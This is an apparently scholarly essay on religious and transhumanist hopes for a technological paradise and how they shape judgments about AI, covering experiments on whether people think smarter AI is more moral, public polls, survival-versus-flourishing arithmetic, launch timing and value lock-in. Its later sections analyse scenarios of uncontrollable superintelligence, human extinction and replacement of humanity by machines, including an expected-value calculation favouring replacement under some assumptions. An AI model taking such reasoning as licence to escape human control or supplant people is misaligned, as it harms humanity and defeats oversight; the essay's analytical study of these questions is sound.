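In 1998, two teams of astronomers studying exploding stars found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. If the acceleration continues, the universe will never collapse, and it will have event horizons. Distant galaxies will recede too fast for anything sent from here to catch them, so humanity could never reach most of the galaxies it can see. Tipler told Horgan that his main mistake was to expect the universe to accelerate while it contracted rather than while it expanded. But even with that correction, the resurrection in his theory could happen only if something stopped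 the acceleration and then reversed the expansion. That remains possible, since nobody knows how the "dark energy" behind the acceleration will behave in the distant future.

Even in a collapsing universe, the last computer would bring people back only if it wanted to. With unlimited memory, this would take a trivial share of its resources, but a mind that did not care about dead humans would have no reason to use even that. The London Review of Books describes Tipler's Omega Point as uniting infinitely many "loving minds". A collapsing universe might give these minds the knowledge and power to resurrect people, but it would take a separate argument to show that they would be loving.

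### The New God Argument

Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon and transhumanist writer, first formulated the New God Argument with Joseph West in 2008. In *New God Argument Version 4.0*, Cannon (2026) argues that people who trust in humanity's superhuman future should, to be consistent, also trust in something that may qualify as God. He does not claim to prove that God exists.

The first half of the argument says that at least one of these claims is true:

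1. Human civilisation will probably die out before it becomes superhuman.
2. Once superhuman, it will probably centralise power in what Cannon, like Bostrom, calls a singleton.
3. Superhuman civilisations would probably be more compassionate than we are.

Cannon assumes that the first two are false, which leaves the third. The second half has the same form, adapting Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation. Either we will probably die out first, or our descendants will probably not create many worlds that repeat our evolutionary history, or a superhuman civilisation probably created our world. The reason is that if such civilisations create many copies of their past, the copies vastly outnumber the originals, so we are more likely to be in a copy. Cannon again assumes that the first two claims are false, and concludes from the two halves that a superhuman civilisation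 probably created our world and that such civilisations are probably more compassionate than we are.

In some earlier versions of the argument, Cannon based the step from power to compassion on the idea that the power to destroy grows faster than the power to defend. Suppose a million members of a civilisation could each destroy it, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year. The civilisation has about a 37% chance of surviving one year, and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of surviving ten. For it to have a 90% chance of lasting a thousand years, each member's yearly chance of destroying it would have to be about one in ten billion. A very old civilisation in which many individuals hold such power must therefore contain hardly anyone who would use it. Cannon thinks cooperation on this scale would be practically the same as compassion.

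O'Gieblyn describes an "Argument for Virtuous Engineers", which holds that anyone able to build a simulated world must be good, because advanced technology requires long-term stability, stability requires social harmony, and only virtuous beings can achieve that harmony. Long-term stability does require people to refrain from destroying their civilisation, but they can show that restraint because they fear punishment, because others are watching, or because they live there too. The Soviet Union put the first satellite into orbit under a government that jailed its critics, so sophisticated engineering does not require much virtue. A simulated world might take far longer to develop than a satellite, but a dictatorship with better surveillance might also last longer.

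Even real compassion might not extend to us. The members of a superhuman civilisation would have to get along because each could do the others serious harm, but humans could not harm them, least of all humans in a simulation. Fox and Shulman made this point about cooperation between unequal powers. An early version of Cannon's argument tried to solve this problem with something like the Golden Rule. A civilisation that creates worlds like its own past has reason to think that someone created its world too, so it will probably treat its creations at least as well as it thinks its own creators should treat it. The principle is attractive, but a civilisation's kindness to its creations cannot change how its creators have already decided to treat it, so civilisations would follow the principle only if they already cared about fairness.

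The word "probably" raises another difficulty. Suppose a superhuman civilisation has a 60% chance of decentralising power, 80% of decentralised civilisations are compassionate, and no centralised ones are. Decentralisation is then probable, as Cannon assumes, but the chance of compassion is only 48%. If extinction is also unlikely, all three claims in the first half of the argument are false.

Fox's objection that most complex goals are incompatible with human survival is more general. Cannon answered in 2010 that general benevolence is not the same as human survival, which is true but gives humans little reassurance. He also doubted that an inflexible superintelligence could last, because it would face the same evolutionary pressures that have made humans more benevolent. But those pressures come from rivals and partners, and a superintelligence that controlled everything would have neither.

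The current version of the argument deals with this by listing the singleton as a separate possibility, which Cannon assumes will not happen. Fox's objection therefore becomes a doubt about that assumption, which Cannon defends as something we may have practical and moral reasons to trust and work for. This defense makes sense for the future, where trust can affect the outcome, just as a team that trusts it can win may play better. But trust cannot affect whether somebody created our world, because that is a question about the past.

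The two halves of the argument also conflict. Worlds that repeated our evolutionary history would repeat its plagues, famines and massacres, and it is hard to see why a compassionate civilisation would create even one of them, let alone many. Believers in God have long faced this problem. O'Gieblyn, who lost her faith at Bible school partly because of it, was drawn to transhumanism because nobody was to blame for the suffering on the way to paradise. The New God Argument posits a creator, who could again be blamed. A defender could borrow a traditional answer, that beings can become wise and loving only in a world with real dangers, but a superhuman creator could presumably have achieved this with fewer children dying.

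### Heaven as a gift

Many Christians reject the whole idea of reaching heaven through technology. They usually object to how people would get there and what they would find, and these objections would still apply if the technology worked.

Delport compares transhumanism with theosis, the Christian doctrine that humans are meant to share in God's own life. The fourth-century bishop Athanasius wrote that God became human so that humans might become God. In this tradition, people cannot complete the change by their own efforts, because union with God is a gift. Delport calls secular transhumanism a "parody" of the doctrine because it keeps the transformation but replaces grace with technique. Delport accepts that technology can improve human life and perhaps even help people become more virtuous, but objects to expecting it to defeat death, which Delport thinks only God's love can do.

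Cannon (2026) replies in *Postsecular Christian Transhumanism* that the Bible tells people to pursue theosis. Peter encourages believers to share in the divine nature, and Jesus tells his disciples that they will do greater works than his. Cannon thinks God can work through natural means, so a resurrection that scientists understood would still be a resurrection. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a gift. A patient who recovers thanks to a new drug can be grateful to God, to the chemists or to both. In Delport's view, though, the drug could never be the purpose of the gift.

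In *The Heaven of the Transhumanists*, published in Genealogies of Modernity, the philosopher Geoffrey Karabin criticises what people would do in a digital heaven. A transhumanist magazine promised that an uploaded person could be a lion, a tree or the paint on a ceiling. Karabin contrasts this promise with the French philosopher Gabriel Marcel's view that hope for an afterlife begins with love for somebody else. To love a person, Marcel wrote, is to tell them, "Thou, thou shall not die." On this view, heaven preserves people and their relationships, while unlimited self-invention treats each self as disposable once a more exciting one is available.

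This is a good criticism of the magazine, but it does not apply to everyone who hopes to defeat death with technology. Fedorov wanted the living to raise the dead through shared work, and a woman who hoped a computer could bring back her mother would be thinking much like Marcel. Karabin could still ask whether the computer would return her mother or only a convincing copy. O'Gieblyn observes that early Christians had a similar dispute over whether the resurrection had to include the body. Transhumanists who prefer freezing to uploading have reopened that dispute, apparently without being aware of it.

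The political philosopher Eric Voegelin complained that modern movements turn the salvation believers expected beyond this world into a goal within history. Bentz (2025), in *Homo Deus as Utopian Myth*, applies this criticism to the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who writes that people will try to upgrade themselves into gods. Bentz reads him as a prophet who would let nothing, including morality, stand in the way. That seems unfair, because Harari writes that people are likely to pursue bliss and immortality "even if it kills us", which sounds at least as much like a warning as a recommendation, and he calls his scenarios possibilities rather than prophecies.

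Voegelin's complaint is too broad if it covers every religious hope that people try to fulfil themselves. For centuries people prayed for deliverance from smallpox, and in the twentieth century doctors eradicated it. Trying to fulfil that hope was not a mistake. The complaint is more convincing when people also expect the result to be final and perfect. Bentz cites the philosopher Thomas Molnar, who noticed that a utopian can explain every failure by saying the perfect state has not arrived yet, and can credit that state with every success in advance. A doctor who promised to end smallpox could not do this, because anyone could count the cases.

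### Does a religious origin make a forecast false?

Thelot describes a six-stage pattern in stories about the end of the world: the present is bad, a prophet gives a warning, hard times follow, humanity's survival is in doubt, someone intervenes, and a perfect age begins. Talk of superintelligence fits the pattern, with AI researchers as the saviours. Thelot concludes from this that policymakers should give warnings about AI less weight, and that the warnings are mainly interesting for the old, buried fears behind them.

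The conclusion does not follow, because a true story can fit most of Thelot's pattern. In the 1970s, chemists warned that gases from spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. Scientists later found a hole over Antarctica, governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and the layer is slowly recovering. A religious author does not make a theory false either. Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed in 1931 that the universe began in a single "primeval atom". Some physicists disliked the idea partly because it sounded like Genesis, but the evidence later supported it. Measurements of exploding stars counted against Tipler's equally theological forecast, and they would have counted against it just as much if an atheist had made it.

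A religious origin can weaken the evidence that comes from people believing the forecast. Suppose we give a forecast a 10% chance of being true before hearing anyone make it. If people would certainly make the forecast were it true, and would make it 20% of the time were it false, hearing it should raise our estimate to about 36%. Now suppose we learn that people like telling this kind of story so much that they would make the forecast 90% of the time even if it were false. Our estimate should then be about 11%. Learning about the origin has removed nearly all the support that the believers provided, but we would need evidence about the world to lower the estimate below the original 10%.

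Past failures are evidence of this kind, though they count more against predictions of paradise than against predictions of human extinction. Thelot mentions a list of more than 200 predicted dates for apocalyptic events. Any prediction of human extinction on that list had to be a failure, because nobody would have survived to record a success. People would be around to record a correct prediction of paradise, but nobody has recorded one.

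Horváth and Lovász (2026), in *Transhumanist Religious Experience*, recommend judging religious experiences as the philosopher William James did, by their effects on people's lives rather than by their causes. On this view, a simulated vision that makes somebody kinder has value even though a machine produced it. The test is sensible for experiences but poor for forecasts, because a man might become calmer and more generous by expecting a computer to resurrect him, even if it never will.

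A religious origin is still a good reason to check a forecast for wishful thinking. O'Gieblyn writes that transhumanism is seductive because it promises to restore "the transcendent hopes that science itself has obliterated", and people who badly want something to be true tend to accept weak arguments for it. The date is one thing to check. According to Krüger, Kurzweil expected in 1999 that humans and machines would have merged by 2099, but his 2005 book moved the great change up to 2045, when he would be 97. The 2045 date may be right, since Kurzweil has done better on AI than on medicine, but he also has more reason to hope for it.

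Some forecasts keep a religious conclusion after giving up the reason for it. Christians who believe that heaven will be good and last forever can explain that a perfectly good and eternal God will make it so. An author who replaces God with a computer needs a new explanation. Tipler tried to derive the eternity from physics, and Cannon tries to derive the compassion from the conditions for survival. Both attempts have serious problems, but they do offer an explanation. Many popular accounts of the coming paradise describe a machine with godlike knowledge and power and assume that it will also be kind.

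## How expectations of utopia affect judgments about AI's future

Like writers of popular forecasts, some ordinary people assume that a very clever machine would be kind. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine preregistered experiments that looked for this assumption among 3,895 participants, mostly British. The assumption matters in practice because anyone deciding how quickly to build superintelligence, or how much risk to accept, needs some idea of how good the world would be afterwards.

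### What people infer from intelligence

In Study 1a, 695 participants read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. Some read that many tests by experts had shown Tom or OmegaAI to be extremely intelligent, others read that the tests had shown very low intelligence, and the rest read similar reports about morality. Participants were asked to suppose that the tests were entirely correct, and then rated how moral, trustworthy and dangerous Tom or OmegaAI would be on scales from 1 to 7.

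Participants who read about high intelligence gave higher ratings for morality (F(1,320) = 39.95, partial η² ≈ 0.11). This effect size converts to a gap of about 0.7 standard deviations, which is fairly large for a description that did not mention character.

In Study 1b, participants rated Tom and OmegaAI before and after a breakthrough raised their intelligence from very low to superhuman. Tom's breakthrough was a pill, and OmegaAI's was an advance in machine learning. The study's coefficients imply that Tom's morality rating rose by about 0.2 points and OmegaAI's by about 1.1.

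"Moral" could mean that the machine understands right and wrong or that it cares about them. Studies 2a, 2b and 3 therefore measured moral competence, such as predicting which actions would turn out badly, separately from moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harm. The hopeful argument relies on competence at its second step and motivation at its third. Myers and Everett also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal one has, which is close to Bostrom's definition. By that definition, greater intelligence gives no obvious reason to expect kinder goals.

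Participants expected them anyway. In Study 2a, the level of intelligence affected competence (partial η² = 0.50) much more than motivation (0.16), but the effect on motivation was still substantial. Study 2b repeated the before-and-after design. In Study 3, participants said directly how much they thought the rise in intelligence would change each trait. The table gives the changes, measured in standard deviations.

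| Rating | OmegaAI, Study 2b | Tom, Study 2b | OmegaAI, Study 3 | Tom, Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral motivation | +1.07 | +0.56 | +0.92 | +0.89 |
| Trustworthiness | +1.05 | +0.12 | +0.78 | +0.22 |
| Danger | −0.17 | +0.29 | +0.46 | +0.20 |

Participants trusted the more intelligent AI more, but did not consistently think it was less dangerous. Intelligence had no effect on the perceived danger from OmegaAI in Studies 1a and 2a. Perceived danger fell slightly in Study 2b, but the evidence for this is weak, and in Study 3 participants expected the danger to rise with intelligence. Myers and Everett suggest that a more intelligent machine could do more harm, but that people also expect it to be less willing to, so the two effects partly cancel out.

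Study 3 hints that people can tell an amoral expert from a good one. Participants who expected a larger rise in motivation also expected a larger rise in trustworthiness. Among those who expected the same rise in motivation, participants who expected a larger rise in competence were slightly less trusting. They seem to have been wary of a machine that understood morality better without caring about it more. They may have been wrong, though, to expect caring to grow with intelligence.

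### What the vignettes cannot show

These results show that people expect a more intelligent machine to be more moral, but not that they expect it to be good. A rating that rises from 2 to 3 out of 7 is still low. The main studies also started with a machine of very low intelligence, which may seem incapable of caring about anything, so its moral rating was likely to rise. Two of the pilot studies partly address this problem, because they started with an AI comparable to current models and participants still expected it to become more moral as it became more intelligent.

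Another possibility is a halo effect, in which one good quality leads people to assume others. Myers and Everett doubt that this is the whole explanation, partly because raising morality changed ratings of intelligence more than raising intelligence changed ratings of morality. Their coefficients support this for Tom (about 0.55 points against 0.22) but not for OmegaAI (about 1.0 against 1.1). A simple halo should also have made the clever machine seem safer, and its failure to do so consistently is a better reason for doubt.

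Participants may also have been reasoning sensibly from experience. More capable models do often agree more closely with human moral judgments, though developers' training may explain this. Myers and Everett point out that the belief that intelligence makes AI good could become less accurate if it leads people to stop demanding the safety work that makes it roughly right today.

Finally, participants' answers about OmegaAI had no consequences for them. The studies did not test whether participants would let a cleverer machine manage their savings or would vote for weaker safety rules.

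### What the public expects

Americans are not cheerful about AI, though we might expect them to be if they simply trusted intelligence to bring goodness. Pew Research Center (2026) reports that the share who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in November 2021 to 52% in June 2026, while the share who felt more excited fell from 18% to 9%. Nearly all of the rise in concern came between December 2022 and August 2023, in the first months after ChatGPT appeared. In *Americans and AI 2026*, a survey of 5,119 adults by Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next twenty years and 40% expected a negative one.

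People who work on AI are more hopeful about it than the public. In a 2025 Pew survey, 56% of experts and 17% of the public were favourable about AI's long-term effects. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) reports lower figures for both groups, 33% of practitioners and 10% of the public. Experts know more about the technology, but many earn their living from it, so the gap alone does not show who is right.

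These polls are compatible with the experiments, because they cover everything AI might do to society, including what people might do with it. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 52% of Americans worry more about humans using AI to do harm, 33% worry more about AI agents acting on their own, and 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A person could expect a clever machine to be well-meaning and still fear its owners. But three-quarters of Americans also think AI itself is incapable of making ethical decisions, although a majority expect it to relieve suffering, according to *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* (Weimer, 2026).

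Many people expect AI to solve hard problems without expecting it to make life in general much better. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza surveyed 1,026 Swedes in 2024 for *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025). About 83% expected AI to bring major medical breakthroughs, but only 40% expected it to greatly improve living standards.

The largest group in the Swedish survey, about 47%, were optimists, who mostly expected benefits and few harms. Another 42% were ambivalent. Most of this ambivalent group expected medical breakthroughs, and about 65% of them also expected superintelligent machines beyond human control. In the whole sample, 34% expected uncontrollable superintelligence but only 28% expected AI that could do every job as well as a human, which is hard to reconcile. When people are asked about such unfamiliar things, their answers may reflect a mood as much as a forecast.

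### Survival and flourishing

For people who set priorities, a vague hope about the future can become a number with large consequences. MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell estimate the expected value of the future by multiplying two quantities:

value = S × F

S is the chance that humanity avoids losing nearly everything this century, for example through extinction. F is how good the future will be on average if humanity avoids that loss, as a share of how good the best feasible future would be.

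MacAskill's main example uses S = 0.8 and F = 0.1, which are close to his own estimates. The low value of F rests on arguments that near-best futures are rare, including the product model. The expected value is 0.08. Making survival certain would raise it to 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Leaving survival at 80% but making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising F from just 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain.

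Someone who accepts the hopeful argument would put F much higher. If survival brings 90% of the best feasible value, perfecting survival gains 0.18 and perfecting flourishing only 0.08. Survival is now the larger problem, by a factor of 2.25. The general formula for the ratio of the two gains is

ratio = S(1 − F) / (F(1 − S)).

The table keeps S at 0.8 and changes only F.

| F | Gain from perfecting survival | Gain from perfecting flourishing | Ratio |
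|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 0.99 | 0.198 | 0.008 | 0.04 |

The two problems are equally large when F equals S. Moving from F = 0.1 to F = 0.9 changes the ratio by a factor of 81, so two people who agree on the risk of extinction can disagree about what to work on because they picture the surviving world differently.

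The model also treats S and F as independent, which they may not be. MacAskill and Trammell imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. A well-run world has a 2% risk of catastrophe and an F of 19%, and a badly run one has a 38% risk and an F of 1%. On average, the risk is 20% and F is 10%, as before. But if somebody prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that they live in the badly run world (0.38 out of 0.40). The future they have saved is worth only 1.9% on average, about a fifth of the 10% they might have assumed. This matters less to an optimist. If F were 99% in the well-run world and 81% in the badly run one, the average would be 90%, and a rescued future would still be worth about 82%.

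These figures measure the size of each problem, not how much a year's work on it would achieve. MacAskill and Trammell guess that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival, since most people already want to stay alive, but also 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on. One company can pay for research into keeping AI under control, while rights for digital minds or rules for settling space would probably require agreement between many governments. They think the two factors roughly cancel out, so they conclude only that flourishing is at least a comparable priority.

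The model also assumes that F is positive. If surviving futures were worse than extinction on average, raising the chance of survival would make things worse. So an optimist and a pessimist who both use this formula could disagree about whether preventing extinction is good at all.

### Haste

The expectation of a wonderful future is also a reason to hurry, because people who die before it arrives will miss it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when to develop superintelligence if only the interests of people alive now count. He compares developing it to "risky surgery" for an otherwise fatal condition, because without it all of these people will eventually die. He finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In many of his models, the best plan is to reach human-level AI quickly and then pause briefly before deploying it fully.

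A belief in utopia can make an enormous risk look reasonable. In a hypothetical case, a woman has forty years left to live. If superintelligence goes well, she will live for a thousand years, and if it goes badly, she will die at once. If she wants only to maximise her expected years of life, she should accept any chance of success above 4%, because 4% of a thousand is forty. But if success would give her only eighty years, she needs a chance above 50%.

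The prospect of living a thousand years has much less effect on when to risk launching a superintelligence. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is now 20% and a woman has a 1% chance of dying in any given year. If she waits a year, she has a 1% chance of missing a launch that had an 80% chance of success, so waiting lowers her chance of reaching the long life by 0.8 percentage points. Waiting is worthwhile if a year of safety research would reduce the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.8 percentage points. The length of the life hardly affects this comparison, because she could lose the same thousand years by waiting or by launching. The best time to launch depends mainly on how quickly research makes the launch safer, and that progress may be fastest once there is a finished system to study.

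If we also count future generations, even a tiny reduction in extinction risk would justify a long delay. If a good future would last a billion years, delaying it by one year loses about a billionth of it, while extinction loses all of it. In a note introducing *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, Bostrom says that he left out this perspective and that other important factors would also affect the best timing. Replying to a critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper, he added that the view that counts only existing people is not the one he would endorse all things considered.

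In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström nevertheless reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. At 58, he might himself benefit from faster development, but he fears that AI will kill him before he is 65.

The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent, since a patient can refuse an operation but nobody can opt out of a catastrophe that kills everyone. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of 2,000 American adults either wanted no superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable or wanted none ever, while only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. The institute campaigns for limits on AI and explained the terms to participants first, which might have influenced their answers. But Quinnipiac's more recent poll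 also found support for caution, with 30% of Americans wanting companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated and another 47% wanting them to slow down.

Someone who infers that an AI will be good because it is intelligent has a further reason to hurry, because the inference makes the risk look smaller and the benefit look larger. If the woman reasoned this way, she would be wrong about both her chance of success and what success would bring.

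### Locking in values early

People who think they already know what the best world looks like have a reason to make it permanent while they can. Suppose a council could fix its values forever by building them into machines that nobody can change, and that the best feasible world is worth 1. If the council waits, there is a 60% chance that further reflection will lead to a world worth 0.7, and a 40% chance that a worse group will seize power and leave nothing of value, so waiting is worth 0.42. A council that values its present plan at 0.9 will act now, while one that values the same plan at 0.1 will wait.

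MacAskill's warning against committing to any single vision of the ideal is most useful to the confident council. If its plan is really worth 0.1, the council's confidence leads it to give up more than three-quarters of the value it could have expected from waiting.

Believing that a superintelligence would discover the moral truth leads to a different mistake. It gives people a reason not to lock in their own values, since the machine would find better ones, but also a reason to give the machine permanent control. If they do so and the belief is wrong, they will have made the machine's errors permanent instead of their own. MacAskill and Trammell suggest choosing an AI's values so that it helps people keep thinking and avoid premature commitments if they stay in control, and still produces a good future if they don't.

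### Accepting replacement by machines

That second aim makes sense only if a future without human control could have value. MacAskill and Trammell assume it could, and they think some people should work on improving such futures.

People's willingness to accept replacement by machines depends on what they expect of humans as well as of machines. Suppose a future under human control would be worth 0.1, while a future under machine successors would be worth 0.9 if the machines turned out to be good and 0 otherwise. On expected value alone, replacing humanity is better if the machines have more than about an 11% chance of being good. If the human future would be worth 0.5, that chance has to be above about 56%. Pessimism about people can therefore support replacement as much as optimism about machines does, even for someone who doesn't share Moravec's pride in the "children of our minds."

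People who infer moral motivation from intelligence are likely to overestimate the machines' chance of being good. Someone who thinks "they will be so much cleverer than us" may put the chance at 60% when the other evidence supports 5%, and would then favour replacement in both versions of the example.

The calculation also leaves out whether machines would replace humans gently or by force, which is the difference between Tegmark's "descendants" and "conquerors" scenarios. One can accept MacAskill's argument and still care about that difference, since he does not claim that people should always maximise the good by whatever means. Most people would object strongly to being replaced. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, replacement and extinction were among the top reasons for not developing advanced AI, while the top reasons for developing it were solving major problems and creating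 abundance.

### Three doctrines about AI's future

Experts who advise governments on AI seldom base their forecasts on the idea that intelligence will make a machine good. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) sorts experts' public statements into three groups.

| Doctrine | Pace of progress | Who controls superintelligence | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
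| Dominance | Fast | Whoever builds it first | One country or group can overpower all the others |
| Extinction | Fast | Nobody | Humanity dies out or permanently loses power |
| Replacement | Usually slower | Not central, since AI stays less transformative | AI does many or most human jobs, but states and economies continue |

"Replacement" here means that machines take over people's work, not that they succeed humanity as a species.

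Believers in the dominance and extinction doctrines mostly accept the hopeful argument's first step, that superintelligence would be enormously capable. They disagree about whether people can solve the technical problem of controlling it in time, but neither group expects it to be good without that work. Believers in the replacement doctrine mostly doubt that AI will become so powerful. Their expectations range from new jobs and rapid growth to almost nobody having work, which might weaken democracy because rulers would no longer depend on workers.

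The groups overlap. Amadori and colleagues place the hopeful essays by Altman and Amodei in the replacement group, because they describe enormous scientific progress in a world whose politics and economy are still recognisable. But both men also expect very rapid progress, and Amodei has put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25%. The classification may also leave out some optimists. Someone who expects a superintelligence to take control and rule kindly does not fit any of the three groups. Amadori and colleagues were mainly interested in national and global security, and they work at ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, and at the AI company Conjecture.

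The doctrines affect how survival compares with flourishing by changing S, the probability of survival. Amadori and colleagues quote Yudkowsky's estimate that the chance of extinction is above 95%. If S is 0.05 and F, the value of the future if we survive, is 0.1, then perfecting survival adds 0.095 to expected value and perfecting flourishing adds 0.045. Survival is then about twice as important, even for somebody who expects a poor future after survival. If the chance of extinction is 50%, as Geoffrey Hinton estimates, and F is still 0.1, flourishing is nine times as important as survival.

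Countries that hold different doctrines may also come into conflict. A government that holds the dominance doctrine might take extreme measures to stop a rival from developing superintelligence. If the rival holds the replacement doctrine, it will see those measures as an unprovoked attack on an ordinary industry.

Hopes for utopia can make such a race more dangerous. Suppose that if a government works carefully, the race has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, and the government has a 50% chance of beating its rival if there is no catastrophe. If it cuts corners, those chances rise to 15% and 70%. Suppose also that the government values catastrophe at 0, the best feasible future at 1, and its own victory at 0.9. If it values its rival's victory at 0.1, cutting corners raises the expected value from about 0.48 to 0.56. If it values its rival's victory at 0.8, cutting corners lowers the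 expected value from about 0.81 to 0.74. The government expects the same utopia from winning in both cases, but it has a reason to take the extra risk only if it thinks its rival would build something much worse.
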